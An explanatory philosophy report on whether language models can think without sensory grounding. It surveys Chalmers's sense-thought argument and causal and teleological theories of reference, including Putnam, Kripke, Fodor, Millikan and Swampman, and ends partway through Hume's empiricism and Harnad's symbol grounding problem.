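# Does thinking require sensory grounding? Representation, concept acquisition and whether language models can have beliefs

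## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a mind needs senses to think. Empiricists hold, roughly, that the materials of thought come from the senses, while rationalists hold that at least some thinking does not need sensory materials. The dispute now extends to large language models, which are computer systems that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then converse, answer exam questions and write programs. A language model can discuss the taste of coffee without ever having tasted anything, and people disagree sharply about whether it is thinking when it does so.

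The philosopher David Chalmers put the sceptical case into standard form in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. As Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states it, the argument runs:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But it is a reconstruction, and some of the sceptics Chalmers has in mind defend slightly different conclusions. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot connect its utterances to the world. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued that word meaning has to rest on perception and action. Both claims concern what the cognitive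 scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990, the question of how the symbols in a computer come to mean anything.

Some opponents reject premise 1, arguing that incoming text is a kind of sensory input, or that newer models that take in images and sound have senses in a more ordinary way. The second reply doesn't challenge the conclusion for text-only models. Chalmers focuses on premise 2, arguing that a being with no senses could still think, about arithmetic for instance. A more conciliatory way to reject premise 2 is to grant the sceptics that thinking about water or Barack Obama requires some causal connection to them, but hold that language supplies this connection because the people who produced the words had contact with those things. Chalmers accepts this as well.

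In March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate titled *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Lake, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning took the "yes" side, and Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan took the "no" side.

### Representation, concept, reference, belief

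A pedestrian sees a cab coming and steps back onto the kerb. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) summarises the account that most cognitive scientists favour, on which some state inside the pedestrian stands for the cab and allows her to fit her behaviour to it. An internal state that is about something, and can be correct or incorrect about it, is called a representation.

The content of a representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being so. Suppose a white wall looks red because it is lit by a hidden red bulb. The viewer's state has the content that the wall is red, which is false. Martínez points out that if a state simply meant whatever caused it, the viewer's state would mean something like "red, or white under a red bulb" and could never be false. Since a representation must be able to be wrong, a causal link alone is not enough for representation, and theories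 of content differ mainly over what to add.

Concepts are the components of thoughts. In an example from Shea's *Concepts* (2024), someone who thinks that birds fly uses her concept of birds and her concept of flying. She can combine the same concept of birds with others to think that birds have feathers. By convention, capital letters name concepts, as in BIRD, RED and TWO. Psychologists sometimes use "concept" for everything a person knows about birds. Shea calls this knowledge a "conception" and keeps "concept" for the mental representation itself, which prevents confusion later.

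Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing or kind it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) opens with the example "Barack Obama is a Democrat", which is about a particular man because the name refers to him.

Belief is a lasting state of taking something to be true, and it normally guides inference and action. In an example from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. Philosophers use the word more broadly than everyday English, which sometimes reserves it for creeds or hesitant opinions. They also distinguish believing from other attitudes toward the same content, such as hoping or doubting that there is beer in the fridge. For Chalmers, thinking includes both momentary acts, such as judging and wondering, and standing states, such as believing,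 though his main example is judging. "Genuine thought" in the argument above therefore covers belief.

"Grounding" has two uses in this literature, and writers do not always distinguish them. A concept or symbol has sensory grounding if its content depends on sensing or on the capacity to sense. Referential grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing in the world it is about. Seeing and drinking water might provide both for the concept WATER. But a person who knows Montreal only from newspapers has some connection to the city through the reporters, despite never having perceived it.

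### What counts as sensing

Premises 1 and 2 both use the notion of a sensory capacity, and that notion has several strands. Chalmers separates three: input from the outside world, a rich sensory experience, and a picture-like form of representation, which he calls analog or iconic. Ordinary seeing involves all of them. Each can also be absent from something that we would still be inclined to call sensory:

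| Strand | A case without it |
|---|---|
| Input from outside | Mental imagery, as when someone pictures a friend's face with her eyes shut |
| Sensory experience | Unconscious perception, in which a stimulus affects a person who is not aware of it |
| Picture-like representation | A digital sensor that records a scene as a string of numbers |

Different sceptics care about different strands. Those who worry about how symbols connect to the environment require input from outside, those who think that all thought uses images require a picture-like format, and others stress what it is like to see red. Chalmers lets any one strand suffice. He also counts the bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, but leaves out introspection, the awareness of one's own thoughts, at least to begin with. He is deliberately generous, because the more things count as senses, the weaker premise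 2 becomes and the harder it is to refute.

This generous definition makes the sceptic's premise 1 false, because it requires only input from outside, and a language model receives text from outside. A sceptic can rescue premise 1 by requiring more, such as sensory experience. But "sensory" must then mean the same thing in premise 2, which becomes the claim that nothing can think unless it has had sensory experience, and that claim needs its own defence. The best repair is probably to specify senses other than the intake of language. Premise 1 is then true of a model that has only text, and the argument depends on whether thought requires one of those other senses.

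### The sense-thought thesis

Chalmers calls the careful form of premise 2 the sense-thought thesis. It holds that, necessarily, if a subject has a thought at some time, the subject was able to sense at that time or earlier. The thesis has several versions, and an argument for one may not support another.

One difference is that the human thesis covers only human beings, while the unrestricted thesis covers every possible thinker. Chalmers considers it very likely that a human being born with no working senses, including bodily senses, would never come to think. He can still deny the unrestricted thesis, because a fact about how human brains develop need not hold for a machine. The argument against language models requires a thesis that includes machines, and evidence about infants or human brains can support such a thesis only indirectly.

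The formulation above is past-directed, so it allows a person to lose every sense and go on thinking with what she had gathered before. A present-directed version requires something sensory now, either working senses or what Chalmers calls quasi-sensory capacities, such as visual imagery, which can outlast the loss of sight. In an imaginary case from the philosopher Peter Unger, a person has lost her senses but still thinks and has imagery, and an exact duplicate of her comes into existence with no past. The past-directed thesis implies that the duplicate cannot think, since it has never been able to sense, while the present-directed thesis allows that it can, because it has imagery. People who find it absurd to deny that the duplicate thinks have a reason to prefer the present-directed version, though people who hold that a thought's content depends on the thinker's history may accept the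 denial.

The thesis also leaves open how thinking depends on sensing. A causal claim is about where thoughts come from, for example, that nobody acquires the concept RED without seeing red things. A constitutive claim is about what thoughts consist of, for example, that the concept RED has a stored visual impression as one of its parts. The causal claim could be true and the constitutive one false if seeing red merely triggered the development of a concept with nothing visual in it. Chalmers observes that philosophers usually mean the constitutive claim, while cognitive scientists sometimes mean one and sometimes the other. He avoids choosing between them by framing his own thesis in terms of possibility. If a being could think without ever having had senses or imagery, then thinking in general doesn't have to come from the senses or be made of sensory material.

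Aristotle's claim that the soul never thinks without an image is closest to the present-directed version of the thesis. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, and Hume that all our simple ideas derive from simple impressions; both claims are past-directed. Against the thesis, Plato held that the soul thought about the forms, the eternal objects of knowledge, before it had a body or senses, and Descartes described a pure intellect that works independently of the senses. Kant sought a middle position. His remark that thoughts without content are empty sounds like support for the empiricists, but Chalmers calls his final views complicated, and they do not fit neatly under any version of the thesis.

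Aquinas accepted the thesis for human beings only. In the *Summa Theologiae*, under the heading *Whether there is only intellectual knowledge in the angels?*, he reasons that angels have no bodies naturally joined to them, that sight and hearing need bodily organs, and that angels can therefore have only intellect and will among the soul's powers. He adds that angels also know individual things without senses, so he rejected the unrestricted thesis for more than abstract subjects like mathematics. Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the slides for the original address, lists Aristotle and Berkeley as making an exception for God, and Thomas Reid for souls or angels. These writers had theological reasons that a modern reader may not share, but their example shows that one can be an empiricist about people without being an empiricist about every possible mind.

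### How engineers train a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training.

In pretraining, the network receives stretches of text and code from a collection that often runs to trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far:

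P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers train it further on sample requests paired with good responses, and then on rankings in which people place the more helpful, honest and harmless responses higher. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

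A text-only model, one whose training data and inputs are all text, has contact with the world only through language. People who had drunk water and crossed rivers wrote the training text, other people judged the model's answers, and users type in their questions. Millière and Buckner describe the link through the training text as causal but indirect, because the world affected the writers, whose text then shaped the weights. Neither side disputes that this link exists, but they disagree about whether a link of this kind is enough.

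Premise 1 fits text-only models best, but many current products are not text-only. Multimodal models also process images, audio or other non-text input. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already came in a text-only and a multimodal version, as Chalmers notes. Developers also build "agents", in which a language model can use outside tools and databases. An agent that looks up a train time gets new information about the world in response to its own action, even if the answer arrives as text. A sound argument about text-only models would therefore not settle what to conclude about these systems. Text-only models are still the better test of the philosophical thesis, because they come closest to having only language.

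### Three questions about a language model

"Can a language model think?" combines at least three questions, and the reasons for answering no to one are often irrelevant to the others.

Is any state of the system about anything? A person can refer to something while knowing very little about it. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can ask who Feynman is, and her question is about Feynman even though she could not tell him from any other physicist. If so little knowledge is enough for people, a model's poor knowledge of a thing does not prove that its words or states fail to refer to it. They may still fail to refer, because the model may lack something else that the person has, such as an intention to use the name as others do.

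Grasp of a concept can be a matter of degree. Tyler Burge described someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in the muscles. Shea explains that her concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, which is why she counts as mistaken about arthritis, with an imperfect grasp of what it is. Similarly, Chalmers holds that a thinker without colour vision can use the word "red" knowledgeably and refer to the colour, but lacks the understanding that comes with seeing it. Someone could therefore accept everything the sceptics claim about the concept RED and still hold that a text-only model can refer to red things.

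A state can represent something without being a belief, so whether a system believes anything is a further question. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them towards deeper water, away from oxygen that would poison them. Fred Dretske's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) presents it, treats the magnets as representing the direction of safe water. It does not attribute beliefs to the bacteria, because they have no integrated set of such states and do not learn by association. Doubts about whether language models have beliefs often have a different basis. Millière and Buckner report the worry that a model's answers change too much with the wording of the question for it to hold any stable view, and giving the model a camera would not by itself make its answers more consistent. Other philosophers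 identify belief with a pattern of dispositions to speak, infer and act, whatever goes on inside, so on their view the question about belief can be addressed without a theory of internal representation.

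## The case that representing a thing requires a causal connection to it

Many philosophers hold that a state can be about a thing only if some causal path connects the two. Their main evidence is imaginary cases that lack such a path but have everything else one might want for representation. In these cases, the result still seems to be about nothing. The best-known cases come from the first chapter of Hilary Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*.

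In Putnam's simplest example, an ant crawling over sand leaves a track that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam holds that the ant has not depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict anyone. An onlooker could use the track as a picture of Churchill, but it does not represent him until someone does.

### Why likeness and fluent talk seem not to suffice

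The ant's track shows that resemblance is not enough for representation, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) gives two reasons that are more general. First, a sitter resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, yet she does not represent the portrait. Second, the concept of a particular tiger represents only that tiger, however many others look exactly like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar example from Dennis Stampe, one of the first to propose a causal theory of representation. Suppose someone photographs Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The picture looks just as much like Trudy, and if it is a bad picture, it may not look much like either of them. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it.

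Putnam accepts that an artist who draws the same line in order to portray Churchill does portray him, and that the ant lacks only this intention. But he points out that having the intention already requires being able to think about Churchill, which is the ability that needs explaining. Mental images do not explain this ability either. Putnam imagines people on a treeless planet who find spilled paint that happens to look like a picture of a tree. They form a mental image exactly like an Earth dweller's image of a tree, but it is not an image of a tree.

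Putnam extends the point to a whole mental life with his brains in a vat. Suppose that every thinking creature is, and always has been, a brain floating in nutrients, wired to a computer that gives it the illusion of an ordinary world. The apparatus came about by chance, so nobody who knew about trees designed it. These brains have experiences just like ours, and they think the words "There is a tree". Putnam argues that they are not thinking about trees, because they have never had any causal connection to trees. He relies on the principle that a term refers to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the causal constraint. Putnam uses the constraint against scepticism. The brains' word "vat" does not refer to real vats either, so their sentence "We are brains in a vat" is false.

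Putnam allows that the brains' words may refer to something else, such as the electrical impulses or the features of the program that produce their experiences of trees. The brains have sensory experience as vivid as anyone's. If Putnam is right that they still cannot think about trees, then experience alone is not enough to connect their thoughts to trees, and the case does not support the view that a language model fails to refer because it has no experiences.

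His third case is closer to a language model. Putnam imagines a machine that takes in and produces sentences, and converses about apples as well as a person does. It has no eyes or hands, so it cannot recognise an apple or pick one up. Two such machines could keep conversing even if the rest of the world vanished. Putnam concludes that the machine's talk of apples does not refer to apples, just as the ant's track does not depict Churchill.

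Putnam also considers an obvious reply, that the machine is connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen them. He thinks this connection is too weak, mainly because the machine would go on talking in the same way if all apples disappeared. This requirement seems too strong. A historian's talk about Julius Caesar doesn't depend on Caesar's continued existence, and someone on a long voyage can think about a friend without knowing that he has died. Either Putnam needs a requirement that applies to apples but not to Caesar, or a connection entirely in the past can be enough. He wrote long before engineers trained models on other people's text, and this report considers later whether such text carries the connection.

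### Names, kinds and their histories

The cases so far test whether reference remains when a causal connection is removed. Two others test whether reference changes when the thinker is connected to something different but stays the same internally.

Putnam's Twin Earth, from his 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", is a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an Earth dweller and her counterpart on Twin Earth would have had the same experiences of the liquid and described it in the same words. Putnam argues that the Earth dweller's word "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O and her counterpart's to XYZ. If someone had brought the Earth dweller a glass of XYZ and she had called it water, she would have been mistaken. Nothing in her head determines what her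 word refers to, so the liquid that she and her community have dealt with must determine it. This conclusion is a form of externalism, the view that what a thought or word is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history.

Twin Earth supports the claim that thinking about a natural kind requires a causal connection to it, but it gives no reason to extend that requirement to arithmetic. The argument works for "water" because the word picks out a kind with a hidden nature, and another kind could share its surface properties. But it is hard to describe a planet where people count, add and subtract just as we do but use "two" for a different number.

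Saul Kripke made a similar case for names in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description its user has in mind. Many people know of Kurt Gödel only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. On the description theory, these people are talking about Schmidt whenever they use the name "Gödel". This seems plainly wrong to Kripke, because they are talking about Gödel and believe something false about him.

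Saul Kripke suggested that names work through chains of use. Someone names a baby, people who were present use the name in front of others, and it spreads from one speaker to the next. A speaker at the far end of the chain for "Gödel" may never have met him or seen a photograph of him. Each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as those she got it from, so someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet has started a new chain. Hans Kamp develops this account by treating the chains as branches of larger networks, made up of the representations in the minds of a name's past and present users.

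Kripke did not claim to have a complete theory, and chains alone do not always give the right answer. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use the name as others did, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, which it still refers to today. Contact after the first naming evidently counts too. Intuitions about the Gödel case also vary. In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues gave versions of it to undergraduates, and those in Hong Kong sided with Kripke less often than those in the United States. But Twin Earth and the photograph of Judy support a causal requirement independently of the Gödel case.

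### From causes to contents

The causal constraint requires an "appropriate" connection, and "appropriate" needs explaining because a mental state that represents dogs can have many causes besides dogs. A fox in bad light may trigger it, as may a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" Whenever a dog does trigger it, so does the pattern the dog casts on the retina. A theory of content has to explain why the state represents dogs rather than any of these other causes, and it can't rely on what the state means, since that is what the theory is meant to explain.

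Fred Dretske began with information, defined in terms of probability. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, state his definition, a state R carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | R) = 1

provided that certain background conditions hold. In a mercury thermometer, for example, the height of the column depends on air pressure as well as temperature. While the pressure stays constant, a given height guarantees a given temperature and so carries information about it.

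A state carries the information that p only if p is true, so a state cannot carry false information. Fodor remarks that correlations can be more or less reliable but that there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. Representations can be false, as the viewer's state is in the white wall case, so Dretske did not equate representing with carrying information.

A frog illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that a state R in the frog's visual system makes it snap, and that flies trigger R nine times out of ten and bees trigger it the other time. We would naturally say that R represents a fly and that the frog is mistaken about the bee. But the probability of a fly given R is only 0.9, while the probability of a fly or a bee given R is 1, so by Dretske's definition R carries the information that a fly or a bee is present. If that is also what R represents, the frog is never wrong. We can remove any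 apparent mistake in this way, by adding its cause to the content. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for "or".

Some theorists weaken the standard and require only that R raise the probability of p. This allows for error, because R can carry information about flies even when a bee has triggered it, but it doesn't settle what R represents. R also raises the probability that a bee is present, and perhaps that it is summer, and the weaker standard gives no reason to say that R represents flies rather than either of these.

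Dretske's first answer relied on learning. A child learns to recognise dogs from a teacher who makes sure that only real dogs, seen clearly, trigger the new mental state. The state acquires its content during this period, so if a fox triggers it afterwards, the child has made a mistake. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. He also argued that a fox seen the day before the lessons ended would have triggered the state too, so the child had apparently learned to respond to dogs or foxes all along. One could reply that the teacher meant the lessons to be about dogs, but this explains the content of the child's state by the content of the teacher's.

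Fodor's own proposal compares the causes with one another. A state means dog, on his theory of asymmetric dependence, if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, while the link from dogs does not depend in the same way on the other links.
3. This dependence holds at the present time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

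Foxes trigger the state because people take them for dogs. If dogs no longer triggered it, foxes would not either, but a person who learned to tell foxes from dogs would still respond to dogs. So when a fox triggers the state, the person has made a mistake. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes an animal salivate only because food did so earlier. Without this condition, salivation might count as a representation of food.

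The Stanford Encyclopedia entry collects several objections. A microelectrode could trigger the state whether or not dogs did, which breaks the second condition. The theory also needs one link to depend on the other but not the reverse, and this fails for minerals that look alike, such as jadeite and nephrite. The frog presents the same problem. If it cannot tell flies from bees, whatever stopped it responding to one would stop it responding to the other. The most serious objection concerns why the effect of foxes should depend on that of dogs. The obvious explanation is that the state means dog and that people confuse foxes with dogs, but this again assumes the content that the theory is supposed to explain.

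According to Robert Rupert's best test theory, which covers only natural kinds, a state refers to the kind that has actually triggered it most reliably during the thinker's life. In the entry's example, a state has occurred in four of six encounters with one kind, all three with a second, and one of four with a third. It refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more often. Words pose a difficulty for the theory, according to the entry, because a small child may think of pigs more reliably when someone asks which animal goes "oink" than when she meets a pig. The theory might then imply that her state refers to the question.

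### Function and error

Teleosemantics explains content by function, where a thing's function is what it was selected for, by natural selection or a similar process such as learning. A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it. A damaged heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood, and a representation can go wrong in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Ruth Millikan's theory, which treats a representation as a message between a producer and a consumer. In the frog, the visual system produces a representation, R, and the machinery that shoots out the tongue consumes it. The content of R is whatever had to be true when this machinery helped the frog's ancestors survive. Food had to be in front of them, so R means that frog food is there. If a bee that stings the frog and is useless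 as food triggers R, then R is false. The theory also rules out the pattern on the retina as the content of R, because that pattern did not feed the frog's ancestors.

Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so she thinks R represents something small, dark and moving. On her theory the frog is right about the bee, and about a pellet an experimenter throws past it. But a frog can still be wrong. One with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

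Paul Pietroski devised a test case to show that Millikan's approach gives the wrong contents. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable inner state that red things trigger. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk straight into a pack of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory the state represents red, which is a more natural result. But according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her theory is not meant to cover the contents of thoughts, beliefs and desires.

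This disagreement affects what kind of causal connection is required. For Neander, small dark things must have caused such states in the past. Millikan doesn't require the nourishing quality of flies to have triggered anything in the frog's eye. It mattered because frogs that ate flies survived and passed on the mechanism. Both theories require a causal history that includes the thing represented, but only Neander's requires that history to involve features the animal can detect. It therefore matters which theory someone has in mind when she denies that a machine has the right connection.

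Philosophers have not agreed on any of these theories. In an online discussion titled *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that neither the informational nor the teleological theories are enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate contents we usually attribute to mental representations. This is a reason for caution in judging whether a particular system represents something, but not much of a reason to give up the causal requirement, because the examples of Twin Earth and the twins in the photograph are just as convincing without a definition of the connection.

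### Things that cause nothing in us

People can think about things that have never affected them, such as unicorns and next year's weather. They can also think about numbers, which do not seem to affect anything. If these are genuine thoughts, not all thought requires a causal connection to the thing thought about.

Most causal theorists concede that representing numbers, or logical notions such as negation, doesn't require a causal connection to them. They offer their theories as sufficient conditions, so a state with the right causal connection has content, but another state might get its content differently. It might get it from conceptual role, the pattern of inferences a concept is used in. On this account, a person's concept of addition is about addition because of how she calculates with it. The concession is sensible, but a causal theorist who makes it can no longer argue that a state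 is about nothing just because it lacks a causal connection. She also has to show that this kind of state needs one.

Causal theorists have a better reply about the future. Millikan and others have pointed out that nobody's thought about tomorrow is an effect of tomorrow. A barometer reading has a similar relation to a coming storm. The storm does not cause the low reading, since it has not happened yet, but falling air pressure causes both. Dretske's definition of information allows for this because it mentions only a probability and does not require p to cause R. A causal theorist can therefore accept a common cause as an appropriate connection.

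A common cause is not enough for representation, however. Fodor observes that we can learn about the barometer from the weather as well as about the weather from the barometer, yet the weather does not represent the barometer. Function can explain the difference, since people make barometers to learn about the weather. Also, almost any two things have a common cause if we go back far enough. If Earth and Twin Earth were in the same universe, they would share a remote origin, but nobody thinks this would have enabled someone on Earth in 1750 to refer to XYZ. The common cause has to be fairly specific, and it is hard to say how specific.

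Thoughts of unicorns need a different reply, because there are no unicorns to cause them. The thought of a unicorn may be made up of simpler representations of a horse, a horn and the one having the other, and the thinker may be causally connected to horses and horns. Fodor can also reply that there might be a law that unicorns would cause thoughts of unicorns if they existed. But laws concern kinds of things, so this second reply does not help with individuals that don't exist.

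In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later used the same reasoning to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by a planet that came to be called Vulcan, which does not exist. His thoughts about Vulcan were still meaningful. A natural explanation is that each name was associated with a description, roughly "the planet responsible for these irregularities", which a person can understand whether or not anything fits it.

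Le Verrier was causally connected to Neptune before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Its gravity had moved Uranus, astronomers had recorded Uranus's positions, and he had studied their records. His thinking about Neptune is sometimes offered as a counterexample to the causal requirement, but it counts only against a requirement that one must have perceived the thing. We are also causally connected to "Julius", the name Gareth Evans introduced for whoever invented the zip, because zips are effects of Julius. But the reference of "Julius" depends on the description, and the causal path to the inventor does not seem to help determine it.

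Suppose someone uses the name "Nova" for the first child who will be born in the twenty-second century. Nova has not affected anyone, so there is no causal path from the child to the speaker. A causal theorist can say that "Nova" refers through its description, as long as the parts of the description, such as the concept of a child, have their own causal connections to the world. Or she can deny that the speaker is thinking about Nova in particular. The speaker can think that whoever is born first will be famous, but this general thought would be the same if a different child were going to be born first. Keith Donnellan took a similar view of such names, holding that the stipulation does not by itself give a speaker knowledge about the individual.

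Both responses weaken the requirement considerably. On the first response, a thinker with a few causally connected concepts can use them to think about many things she has no connection with. The description of Nova also includes "first", which looks like a logical or numerical concept, and such concepts may not need a causal connection at all. On the second, thoughts about particular individuals (often called singular thoughts) still face a strict requirement, but the speaker is nonetheless thinking something that could turn out true or false.

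### A duplicate with no history

In 1987, Donald Davidson introduced the hardest case for theories that rely on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, known as Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and starts to write philosophy, and nobody can tell that he isn't Davidson.

Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the usual account none of his parts has a function. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs and perceives nothing. Davidson, whose own theory also relied on history, accepted a similar result. Many people find such conclusions incredible. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Dan Ryder reports that in an informal survey, his naturalistic colleagues gave this case as their main reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

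The case affects some causal theories more than others. Dogs would trigger the same state in Swampman as in Davidson, so the laws in Fodor's theory could hold from his first moment. But Swampman has no past, so he cannot remember Davidson's wedding, and when he asks after a friend of Davidson's, no chain of use connects him to that person. Even those who are sure that Swampman thinks often hesitate to credit him with such thoughts. It would be reasonable to hold that he can think about dogs as soon as he can respond to them, but that he is not yet connected to particular people.

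In defence of teleosemantics, Neander argues that Swampman's eyes look as though they were made for seeing, and that this misleads us into attributing functions and thoughts to him. She and Millikan also compare their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. In 1700 it was natural to suppose that water could have had a different composition, but on the usual view it could not have. Likewise, a Swampman with thoughts may be conceivable without being possible. David Papineau maintains that teleosemantics concerns only what thoughts are in the actual world, so merely possible duplicates are irrelevant. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up much of the theory's original aim, which was to explain what representation is. Bence Nanay leaves history out entirely and defines a trait's function by what the trait would contribute to the organism's fitness.

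Consciousness makes this case harder to defend. Suppose an individual's experiences depend only on the physical state of her body at the time. Then Swampman has experiences, and if he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which is already a state with content. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue along these lines that some content consists in experience alone and so needs no connection to anything outside the individual. Dretske and Michael Tye reply that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and therefore on the individual's surroundings. If Horgan and Tienson are right, a brain in a vat can think that something is red, but this would not connect its thoughts to any particular tree.

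Intuitions about such an improbable event are weak evidence, but the case suggests that a long history matters more for thoughts about particular people and events than for thoughts about kinds that the thinker can already respond to. Language models, unlike swamp creatures, have a history of training. Whether that history gives their states functions is a separate question.

The arguments for a causal requirement are therefore strongest where two or more things match everything the thinker has in mind. Judy and Trudy fit the photograph equally well, and H₂O and XYZ both fit what people in 1750 knew of water. Something outside the thinker must determine which one the thought is about, and causal history is the most plausible candidate. This supports a causal requirement on thought about particular things and natural kinds, except those a thinker can single out by description. The same problem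 does not arise for numbers and logical notions, so for thought in general these arguments show at most that anyone who thinks about the physical world must have some causal connection to it.

These arguments don't require the causal connection to run through the thinker's own senses. Dretske uses a probability in his definition, Fodor a pattern of laws, and Millikan a history of selection, and none of them mentions seeing or touching. Le Verrier calculated Neptune's position from other people's observations of Uranus. Anyone who believes the connection has to be sensory needs a further argument, and empiricists have usually looked for one in how people acquire concepts.

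## The case that concepts must be acquired through the senses

David Hume gave the classic version of the empiricist argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He divided the contents of the mind into impressions, the vivid states people have while sensing or feeling something, and ideas, the fainter states they have when they think about it afterwards. He claimed that every simple idea originates as a copy of a simple impression. Complex ideas need no impression of their own, since someone who has seen gold and mountains can combine the two ideas and think of a golden mountain.

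Hume observed that simple impressions and simple ideas come in matching pairs, and that the impression comes first. We teach a child what scarlet is by showing her something scarlet, and nobody produces the sensation merely by thinking of the colour. He also argued that a person blind from birth has no idea of colours and a person deaf from birth has no idea of sounds, but that either would gain the missing ideas if they gained the missing sense. Similarly, he thought that someone who has never tasted a pineapple has no idea of its flavour.

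The argument from missing senses works only for ideas that belong to a single sense. A blind person can count, but this doesn't show whether the idea of two comes from the senses, because she could have got it from touch or hearing. Psychologists have also found that blind people know more about colour than Hume supposed.

Hume supplied a counterexample to his own principle. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. Looking at the other shades arranged from darkest to lightest, he notices a larger difference between two neighbours than between the rest. Hume thought the man could imagine the missing shade without ever having had an impression of it, but dismissed the case as too unusual to affect the general rule. It is less unusual than he suggested, because the same could happen with a missing note in a scale. But it gives little support to the view that the senses are unnecessary,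 because the man works out the missing shade from neighbours he has seen. Hume could have said that a simple idea comes either from a matching impression or from ones that closely resemble it, which would still rule out ideas of colour in a person who has never seen any.

Hume's impressions also include emotions and desires, so he did not trace every idea to sight, hearing and the other outer senses. A person can get the idea of anger by being angry. Later empiricists rely heavily on such inner sources to explain abstract concepts.

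### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Hume asked where ideas come from. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considered what a system of symbols would be like without such a source. He criticized the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that a person could follow such rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it.

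Harnad gives the example of a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each unfamiliar character she looks up is defined by others she doesn't know, so she never reaches one she understands. If she already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible. People have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. But Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language like this, and he compares a purely symbolic mind to a person in that position. He adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not make the task easier.

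Harnad's remedy starts from perception. When someone sees a horse, her brain forms what he calls an iconic representation, a likeness of the shape that the horse casts on her retinas. By comparing likenesses, she can tell two horses apart and judge how similar they are. But she cannot yet tell that either is a horse, because there are too many likenesses and they shade into those of mules and donkeys. For this she needs a category detector, which responds only to features that reliably separate horses from the things she might confuse with them. Harnad thinks people learn most of their detectors from experience. He suggests that an artificial neural network could do so too, by receiving feedback on how it names likenesses and adjusting its connections until the names are right.

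The word "horse", once attached to a detector, is an elementary symbol. If the learner has another elementary symbol for "stripes", she can define a new one without any further perception:

zebra = horse + stripes

Someone who has never seen a zebra could use this description to recognise one. The word "zebra" is connected to the world through the words that describe it, and Harnad holds that the rest of a language can be built up in the same way.

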